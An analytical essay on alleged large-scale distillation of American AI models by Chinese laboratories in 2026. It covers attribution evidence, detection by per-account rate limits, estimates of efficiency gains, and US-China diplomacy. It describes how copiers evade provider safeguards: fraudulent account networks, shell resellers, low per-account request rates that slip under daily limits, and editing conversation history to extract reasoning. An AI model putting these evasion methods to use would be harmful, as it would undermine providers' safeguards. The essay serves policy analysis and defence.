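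The agencies supported the charges against each company mostly with lists of the American models it had distilled and the skills it wanted, but some of the lists are weak evidence. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled a dozen American models to train R1 and V3. The dozen include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, both after the period the agencies gave and well after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the updates, but the claim as written cannot be right. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released for others to build on.

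The agencies also repeated the charge that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Two days later, Anthropic reported that only one distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos classes of model. The attempt on Fable that it described was by a different company, Z.AI, which gave up. The government may have had other grounds for the charge against Moonshot, but the advisory's entry on the company states it without supporting evidence.

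### Seven laboratories in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic linked over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and called this the largest distillation attack it had ever measured. It linked over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million in 17 days to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI), and over 400,000 in 20 days to the electronics company Xiaomi. The other two laboratories were MiniMax and SenseTime.

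These figures come to about 190 million exchanges, against 16 million in February. Copying probably grew, but the two totals cover different periods, and Anthropic had also improved its detection. The February figures also left out Alibaba, which was not among the three companies in Anthropic's first report, although the three agencies say it was already distilling Claude models in late 2025. Anthropic had either missed Alibaba or chosen not to name it yet.

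Some of the exchanges also had purposes other than simple copying. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed requests from their own customers to Claude. Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some for training. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training systems, and Zhipu used it to grade and tidy up data it had already collected. All of this broke Anthropic's rules, but not every exchange produced an answer that went into a student model.

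In another respect the counts are too low. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A laboratory that does this never has to contact the teacher model, and the provider sees only other people's conversations, which may have been held for ordinary reasons. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its users' exchanges.

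Anthropic gave the number of accounts for some of these campaigns, which makes it possible to work out how busy each account was.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
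| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

The figure for Zhipu assumes that all its exchanges went through the 273 accounts. Alibaba's accounts averaged about one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate no person keeps up. A daily limit of 200 exchanges per account would have caught both Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would have missed Moonshot and Xiaomi, whose average account made fewer exchanges than many office workers do. A provider therefore needs both a limit on each account and a count of the total across linked accounts, much as nuclear inspectors need separate tests for abrupt and protracted diversion.

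The inspectors at least know which plant they are measuring, whereas an AI provider has to decide which accounts belong together before it can add up their requests. Copiers make this difficult by going through resellers, whose pools of false accounts also serve unrelated customers. Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. It also found that some of the accounts Alibaba was using carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who links too few accounts cannot tell the campaign from ordinary traffic, and one who links too many attributes one company's requests to another.

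Mistakes of this kind would also affect honest customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the three agencies' warning signs included continuous use without idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once. A small software company that leaves automated programs running overnight would show both. The agencies recommended that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, or move them to weaker models without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers and never learn why, which makes this an unusually uncomfortable way to handle the trade-off Toner described to the Senate, between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

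### What Chinese researchers published themselves

In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review is useful because it did not depend on the American companies' logs. Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong project, it found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers generated training material in languages other than Chinese with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then refined and scored the replies before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, also to train a smaller model. Reuters also found that Chinese companies had developed software to automate the work and that specialist workers were preparing the training material.

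These documents confirm, as the logs cannot, that Chinese developers trained models on the outputs of American ones. They also make the distillation look less like a covert campaign, since people who thought they were stealing would be unlikely to publish which models they had used and how many examples they had taken. Researchers around the world publish similar papers, and a few thousand answers collected by a university laboratory look very different from 151 million exchanges through false accounts. But Alibaba appears at both ends of this range, so a company can publish some of its distillation and hide the rest.

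### What the logs show and what the accusers infer

A provider's logs can show how many requests arrived, what they contained, and which accounts sent them. Anthropic's evidence on these points is probably good, although outsiders have only its totals and descriptions and cannot check them against the logs. Thousands of false accounts are hard to explain innocently, except that Chinese users who only wanted to use Claude would also have to go through a reseller. The false accounts therefore show that somebody was evading the ban on access from China, but evidence that the purpose was training has to come from the content and repetition of the requests.

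The accusing company has to infer whether the outputs improved a particular model, because the training takes place on the other company's computers. Anthropic stated flatly that Alibaba had used the transcripts to distil Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may well have good grounds, because the accused companies' own requests to Claude are evidence. They used it to write software for their development work, and SenseTime used it to write the distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. How much the student models gained is a separate question. The "sheer scale" cited by the three agencies does not show that distillation is the core of Chinese development, because a large number of requests is not evidence about the rest of a company's work.

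The claim about the Chinese government is the weakest. The agencies assess that Beijing was "likely" aware, but give no reasons in those passages. Reuters found that government documents, including a national policy on AI in manufacturing that eight Chinese agencies published in January, encouraged distillation but did not instruct companies to distil American models. Promoting a standard technique does not show that officials knew about stolen credit cards or shell companies, and even if they did know, that would not show they had ordered any of it.

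Anthropic's own report contains some evidence against close government direction, at least of the relaying of requests to Claude. The requests that DeepSeek passed on included work on a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau, and Moonshot passed on surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thought likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. A security official who understood the arrangement would have been very unlikely to let his country's police and military material go to an American company.

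The government's accusations may also rely more on the companies' than they appear to. Five laboratories are on both the agencies' list and Anthropic's September list. Only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic had been sharing its findings with the authorities since at least February, and the White House memo called for the government and developers to share more intelligence. If the agencies relied on what the companies told them, the overlap is largely the same evidence counted twice. The differences between the lists suggest that each side had at least some information of its own, or a different standard for naming a company.

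### The accusers' interests

The companies making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and cheap Chinese models take customers from them. Anthropic also supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and said so in its February post. It argued that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the limits don't work, when the progress depends in significant part on copying, and that large-scale copying itself needs advanced chips. The argument may be correct, but it is convenient for Anthropic, which can use the best evidence against a policy it favours as a reason to keep that policy.

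American developers were also open to a similar accusation. They trained their own models on enormous amounts of text without the writers' permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that it is not clear where theft ends and the industry's standard practice begins. This does not make Anthropic's counts false. The company is less likely to have invented them because it is embarrassing to admit that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its checks. Its interest in the matter gives more reason to be cautious about claims that depend on interpretation, such as how much of China's progress the copying explains.

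Whether distillation counts as theft depends on the rule applied. The companies' terms of use, where they apply, forbid training a competitor on any quantity of their outputs, so the Shanghai team's 5,000 answers could be a violation, though a minor one. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation covers only an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation, and Kratsios used nearly the same words in July. This makes scale part of the offence, as it is for composite breaches in international law, but neither Anthropic nor Kratsios gave a number. The Shanghai project is plainly too small to qualify, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, if the count is right, are plainly enough. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would be hard to classify by volume alone, and differ from the university's work mainly in the use of false accounts.

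## Whether small leaks add up to a large transfer

Nuclear inspectors can count in kilograms, but there is no obvious common unit for the Shanghai team's 5,000 answers, Linwei Ding's files and a recruit's memory of failed experiments. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, because a leak is worth as much as the computing power it saves the recipient in reaching the same capability.

### Why insights multiply

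If a leaked training method lets a developer reach the same capability with 80 per cent of the computing power, the developer's chips do the work of 1.25 times as many. A second, unrelated method of the same quality cuts the requirement to 80 per cent of 80 per cent, or 64 per cent. Five such methods cut it to 0.8⁵, about a third, so the chips do the work of 1.25⁵, or about 3.05, times as many. Adding up five gains of 25 per cent would give only 2.25 times.

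Multiplying the gains works only if the insights are independent. Two methods may remove the same waste, such as two ways of filtering bad examples out of the training data, and a developer that has one gains little from the other. If each insight is worth 1.25 times but only three of the five are independent, the total is 1.25³, or 1.95 times. The size of each gain matters as much as the number of insights. Five independent insights worth 1.15 times each give 2.0 times, while five worth 1.35 give 4.5. An outsider can hardly tell an insight worth 1.15 from one worth 1.35, so the total could be wrong by a factor of two even if the count is right.

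### From multiples to months

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012 (95 per cent confidence interval: five to 14 months). If the halving time is H months, an F-fold gain in efficiency equals H × log₂ F months of progress at this rate.

| Halving time | Five independent insights (3.05 times) | Three independent insights (1.95 times) |
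|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 8 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 14 months | 23 months | 14 months |

These figures overstate how much closer a follower gets to the leaders, because the leaders also improve by buying more chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms, which halve the computing power needed every eight months, multiply that by another 2.8, so the leaders' effective computing power grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 3.05-fold gain equals about five months of the leaders' progress, and a 1.95-fold gain equals about three.

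Most measurements put the best open or Chinese models four to eight months behind the frontier, so five leaks of this size could matter a great deal. But the halving estimate covers the years before reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes reasoning as a much larger gain than most other innovations, so a single leak about reasoning might have been worth more than five ordinary ones.

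### What shrinks the total

A leak helps its recipient only until the recipient would have learned the same thing anyway. If a developer learns in January of a method that its inventor publishes in May, it gains only four months' use of the method. The gain may be even smaller. Epoch AI points out that a developer that understood a rival's innovation on the day of its release would still need a new training run, which might take three months. Outsiders can also work out a good deal without a leak. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it from limited public information.

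The value of an efficiency gain also depends on how many chips a developer has. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A threefold efficiency gain would bring a company with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power up to the equivalent of three-tenths, but only if Anthropic did not have the same insight. If the insight came from Anthropic, both companies would have it and the ratio would stay at a tenth. Some methods, including the transformer, bring larger gains in larger training runs, which favours the company with more chips.

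Recipients also need skill to use leaked knowledge. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, and they would presumably need fewer experiments if leaked knowledge had replaced most of their research. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States, since American companies read Chinese papers and examine Chinese open models, and staff move in both directions. The effect on the gap depends on the net flow, which is smaller than the total flow to China.

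### Channels that strengthen each other

Leaks can also be more useful together than separately. Copied answers are of little use to a developer that doesn't know how to train on them, and an engineer who does know still needs the answers. In an invented example, copied data alone give a company a 1.5-fold gain, and a recruited engineer alone gives it a 1.25-fold gain. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 1.9-fold. If the engineer's knowledge raised the gain from the data to 2.5-fold, the total would be about 3.1-fold.

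Experiments that change only how the teacher's answers are prepared show that this knowledge matters. *TraceForge* (2026) describes two student models trained on the same answers, with the reasoning behind them written out by different methods. One model scored under 7 per cent on two programming tests and the other scored about 60 per cent. The better method was the researchers' own and the other did unusually badly, so the gap between two competent teams would probably be much smaller.

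In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a small student model trained on 37 of its teacher's solutions completed 44 per cent of a set of hard tasks when the researchers capped its reasoning at 1,500 characters, 17 per cent when they capped it at 3,000, and 6 per cent with no reasoning. The set had only 18 tasks, so the difference between the two caps is eight tasks against three. Still, a recruit who remembers roughly how short the cap should be can spare a new employer a series of trials with one sentence.

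Leaked knowledge is also more useful to a lab with more computing power. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). If that is true, the smuggling would have made any copied data or leaked methods more valuable to DeepSeek.

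The gains may compound. Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that a developer that copies another model's programming skill can use it to write software, generate training data and run evaluations for its next model. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the speed-up to AI research from using AI was noticeable at most, though it expected this to change within a few years.

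### What a student gains from a teacher

Early imitations looked more capable than they were. In 2023 a Stanford team spent under $600 training Alpaca, a version of a small Meta model, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In a small blind comparison, people preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. Later that year, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested models trained on ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the imitations were close to ChatGPT, but they had mostly learned its style. Tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving showed that they had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the copied data covered well.

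Reasoning traces gave students more to learn from. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models trained on R1's output, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, the one with 7 billion 55.5 and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9. The 32-billion model came close to R1, but it was not much smaller in practice, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters at a time. According to Epoch AI, the reduction in pre-training ranged from a factor of several on a graduate-level science test to a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test.

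DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had complete reasoning traces and could use the teacher's probabilities. Three other studies are closer to what an outside copier could do, or compare what a student learns with and without the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reasoning traces of three American commercial models. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student that learned to carry out tasks on websites. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student that was already good at mathematics and learned from a larger Qwen model.

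| Study | Test | Student before training | Trained without the reasoning | Trained with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Distillation Game* | School mathematics | 0.8% | 3.4% | 52–55% |
| *The Distillation Game* | Harder mathematics | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12–16% |
| *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* | Tasks on websites | – | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| *DistillGuard* | Harder mathematics | 68.4% | 31.4% | 67.8% |

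The student that jumped from 1 to over 50 per cent probably had much of the arithmetic already and learned to lay out an answer, since Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same small model scores above 70 per cent on that test. On harder problems the traces added five points at most. The Qwen student, which started at 68 per cent, gained nothing, and training on the answers alone made it much worse. Distillation thus seems to help most when the student is weak and the problems are fairly easy. A large Chinese developer trying to match the frontier is in a different position, and none of these studies used a student anywhere near the size of its models.

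The match between teacher and student matters too. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports a test of all 55 pairings of 11 teachers and five students, with 5,000 mathematics problems for each teacher. One teacher averaged 72.7 per cent over four tests, and its five students scored from 14.5 to 54.1 per cent after identical training. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has helped to build the open Olmo models, writes from experience in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the most capable model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one sometimes works better.

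More copying brings more benefit only if the copied material is new. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), training on the same data about twelve times over made student models worse at answering questions, and the largest student declined most. With nine times as much independent data, the same amount of training produced an improvement, though on only one of the three question sets used to check it. Millions of near-identical prompts may therefore be worth much less than one would expect from their number, just as overlapping insights are.

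Students also lose things that a headline score does not measure. On 44 problems of an unfamiliar kind, the student in *Interaction Scaling* solved 9 or 11, depending on the run, while its teacher solved 20. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, calls distillation a "lossy projection" for this reason and proposes that developers report what the student has lost.

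Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further over a broad range of skills, but probably not ten times. If "several" means three to five, this is worth roughly five to eight months at the pace of the frontier above. Developers seem able to copy enough text to achieve this. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, puts the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot in February 2026 at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert thought this could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

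### How far behind the followers are

If leaks are large, they should affect the gap between the leaders and everyone else. Epoch AI measured this gap for open models on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in the October 2025 estimate. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months.

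The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. The best open model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap on hacking had narrowed. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it back at six to seven months.

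The true lag may be longer than any of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, probably because developers tune their models to tests they can see. American companies also hold back some of their best models, which indexes can't include until someone outside has tested them. The measured lag also depends on the date. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models appear weeks or months apart, so the gap jumps whenever either side releases one.

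At the pace of progress above, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would put a developer about 11 months behind. The measured lag is several months shorter. Leaks and distillation could explain some of the difference, but so could published research, the followers' own inventions, their tuning to public tests and any error in the tenfold figure. That figure compares Anthropic with two fairly small companies and would be too high for Alibaba.

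### Why a steady lag fits both stories

A follower could stay six months behind the leader either because it advances almost as fast on its own or because it is much slower but continually copies. A simple model shows why the lag alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the frontier advances by one month every month and the follower advances by r months through its own work. Leaks also close a share k of the remaining gap G each month, on the assumption that a developer further behind has more to copy. The gap then changes by 1 − r − kG each month, so it settles at G = (1 − r)/k, which can be the same for different pairs of r and k.

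| Follower's own progress per month | Share of the gap that leaks close each month | Steady lag | Lag a year after leaks stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 months | 1% | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| 0.7 months | 5% | 6 months | 9.6 months |
| 0.4 months | 10% | 6 months | 13.2 months |

All three followers look the same until the leaks stop. The leaks contribute almost nothing in the first row, while the follower in the last row depends on them for most of its speed. Epoch AI leans towards a version of the first case, suspecting that the capability gap has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power has, though it also calls this a weak guess.

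Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives an estimate closer to the second or third row. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, he thinks the Chinese lag, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. This agrees with the five to eight months that a three- to fivefold gain would be worth, but both figures are rough and neither is based on observing what happens when copying ends.

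### Whether distillation is the main cause

An American official familiar with talks in Chengdu in July 2026 said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to the Reuters review in The Straits Times. All three sources spoke anonymously, each side's account suits its own interests, and Reuters reports no figures from either.

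It is unclear how far the gap narrowed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate rests on a benchmark where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, and a small difference in score near the top of a test can represent months of progress. In April the American standards agency, NIST, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia. Epoch AI's general index shows a slightly longer lag for open models in 2026 than before. The official's claim thus explains a narrowing that appears on some tests but not others.

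Several researchers doubt that distillation could be the main cause, because of how developers now train reasoning models. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied traces mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. DeepSeek showed that this starting point is optional by training one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient. Lambert agrees that distillation accounts for a shrinking share of a model's performance, and says it helps most when a developer enters a new field.

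The argument about where the work lies is persuasive, but a good starting point can still save a great deal of time. Both men also openly say that they work for organisations that train on other models' output. Khan's side can reply that, according to the Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. If a copier gets part of the results of that training by paying only for the answers, distillation may have become more valuable as training has become more expensive.

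Asking for the "main reason" is also unhelpful when the causes strengthen each other. In the example of the engineer and the copied data, removing the engineer cuts the total from 3.1 times to 1.5, and removing the data cuts it to 1.25. Either could be credited with more than half of the result, so the American official and the Chinese developers could agree on every fact and still disagree about the cause.

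### Evidence that could decide it

Some Chinese models have been weaker where American outputs were unavailable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which rivalled leading models on general tests. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 76 per cent for the best American models with their safeguards off. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer that learned mainly from Claude would have had few examples to copy. That could explain the gap, but American models had also just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and any follower would have trailed for a while. GLM-5.2's lag on hacking was also about as long as the general lag for open models, which counts against blocking as the cause. A better test would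 compare many skills, some blocked and some not, over several releases.

Companies that stop copying can also provide evidence of how much copying is worth. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, saying that distilling would make it hard to overtake them. If ByteDance keeps pace with the rivals that still distil, their copying is probably worth little. But ByteDance is far richer than most of them, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that a cut-off would hurt small independent companies most, so ByteDance's success would be weak evidence that Moonshot could also do without distilling.

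Anthropic says that its newer defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though the reduction may not last. This is close to the experiment in the last column of the table, and the lag over the following year should in principle show which row is right. But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips abroad at about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, and attributes this to both changes. To separate the two effects, analysts would have to compare companies that lost access to rented chips but had never distilled much with companies that lost both.

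The most direct evidence would come from repeating a training run without the copied data and changing nothing else. Moonshot or Alibaba could do this, and may have, but neither has a reason to publish the result. Outsiders could come closest with Olmo 3, whose training data and methods are public, by training it once with other models' output and once without. That would measure the gain only for a mid-sized model from a developer with modest resources, but it would still be a better basis for an estimate than any that either government has offered in public.

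## Judging intent in the US-China dispute over AI, 2026

Even an exact figure for what copying is worth to Moonshot or Alibaba would not show what the Chinese government intends. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials raised the complaint about distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. According to the Reuters review in The Straits Times, they warned that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official familiar with the talks said the Chinese side was open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

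### Complaints and replies

The talks stayed out of the news until November, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was complaining publicly at about the time they took place. On 21 July he told a television interviewer that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones and could impose sanctions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. Strictly speaking, a watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider puts into its replies to recognise them later. Finding one in a Chinese model would be valuable evidence because it would connect the collected replies to the finished model, which a provider's logs cannot do. But Bessent gave no example and may have meant only a resemblance. A model can pick up another model's phrases, or even its name, from the many web pages that contain AI-written text.

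Bessent then wrote on X that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He said he would consider sanctions and the Entity List if Chinese companies' covert, industrial-scale distillation crossed "the line into IP theft". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods without a licence.

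Both governments condemned theft, but neither specified what counted as theft. In the months before November, Chinese developers asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. The ministry did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

The public argument sharpened in September, after the joint advisory by three American agencies. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The foreign ministry complained of false accusations and smears. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by 18 September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain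 Chinese models.

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that month. Asia Times had expected intellectual property to be near the top of their agenda, but none of the results in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* concerns distillation. The two men agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, before the next meeting Bessent described four aims for the dialogue, none of which concerned copying: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and letting each side alert the other to serious incidents.

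Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Neither government has made public any agreement on distillation.

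The American government acted on chips instead. A rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires overseas data centres to have a licence to rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies headquartered in China, whether or not those companies have distilled anything. As of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). In early December leaders in Congress agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes all three as controls on chips or chipmaking equipment.

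### Concealment and explanations

The Soviet record suggests four signs of bad faith: hiding the conduct, explaining it falsely, continuing after a complaint, and refusing to correct it. Each can point to bad faith by a company or by the government, and the evidence for the two is very different.

Some companies hid what they were doing. Anthropic described thousands of false accounts, a shell company reselling access, and Moonshot customers who received Claude's answers under Kimi's name. A developer that opened accounts under false names to train a competing model entered an agreement it meant to break. That is bad faith, though towards an American company rather than the US government. The case is weaker against a developer that bought access from a reseller, because the reseller accepted the terms.

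None of this shows the Chinese government hiding anything. Its policy documents openly encourage distillation and do not tell companies to distil American models. The developers' request for guidance is also evidence against a centrally directed campaign, since companies acting on orders would hardly need to ask where the limits were. But after companies asked about organised collection of foreign output, the ministry had good reason to suspect that some of them were doing it.

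Outsiders could test the Soviet explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar against the radar's position, direction and design. Moonshot's explanation of the gains in its Kimi K3 model is harder to test, because only the company's own training records could show whether it is true. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot told Chinese media that the model had improved because of changes to the architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation. Anthropic had attributed millions of exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and traced part of it to people associated with the company. A developer can collect millions of replies and still make most of its progress through a better design, so Moonshot's denial could be true but misleading, since it addresses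 only the cause of the gains.

If the commerce ministry meant that Chinese companies don't distil American models, its denial is easier to fault, because researchers at Alibaba had published a paper describing how they did it. The ministry was more probably rejecting the agencies' description of an aggressive and malicious campaign. That is compatible with what Chinese officials said in Chengdu, that distillation is normal. In Geneva in 1988, by contrast, the Soviet delegation publicly repeated a claim that its leader had already given up in private.

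The charge that Americans distil Chinese models resembles the Soviet complaints about the radars at Thule and Fylingdales, and it may well be true. But many Chinese models are open, and their licences often allow people to train on the output, in which case an American company that does so under its own name breaks no agreement. The Soviet complaint had some support in the text of the ABM Treaty, whereas the Chinese one, as ITPro reports it, includes no case of an American developer using false accounts. So far it shows only that distillation is common, which the American agencies had already accepted. The United States could test how serious China is by offering a rule that binds developers in both countries. American companies would lose nothing by the offer if they are not using false accounts.

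### Continuing after a complaint

Whether someone persisted after notice depends on when the notice arrived and who received it.

| Date in 2026 | Who complained | Who heard the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | The public; it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| 23 April | The White House, in the Kratsios memo | American agencies, then the public |
| July | Commerce Department officials | Chinese regulators, in private |
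| 21–22 July | Bessent | The public |
| 8 September | The NSA, CISA and FBI | The public; they named six companies |

DeepSeek and Moonshot clearly persisted. Anthropic named both in February, and in its September report it attributed much larger campaigns to both between May and July. When Anthropic banned false accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. That speed is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because the networks that supply the accounts serve many customers and would replace them regardless of what any one laboratory wanted.

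The same figures show almost nothing about the government. They stop in July, the month American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. Chinese officials could have read Anthropic's February post and the White House's April memo, so they knew of the accusation. But the memo was addressed to American agencies and did not ask Beijing to do anything, and nobody has published counts for the months after American officials asked Chinese regulators to act.

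Later counts will also be harder to interpret. In October Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history, a method some had used to draw out a model's reasoning. If the volume of copied material falls after such changes, the cause may be better defences rather than a change in intent. To show which, providers would have to publish the number of attempts as well as the number that succeeded.

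*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, and cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed this partly on more effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Zhipu's plans still relied on output from American models after the September accusations. The claim comes from one anonymous source and concerns only the company.

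### What correction would look like

A refusal to correct violations could be the best sign of the Chinese government's intent, but there is still little evidence either way. In Chengdu, officials offered to act against theft without accepting that any had occurred. The offer committed them to little, because they could always decide that a given case was not theft.

A better test would be for American officials to give China the details of a few networks that sell access through stolen credit cards and false identities, and see whether the police pursue them. Using stolen cards is presumably a crime in China too, so the police could act without China changing its view of distillation. If they did nothing after receiving good evidence, that would suggest tolerance much more strongly than anything now public. Even so, a government may fail to act because local police are busy or because it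 resents the American chip rules, and tolerating resellers is not the same as directing Alibaba.

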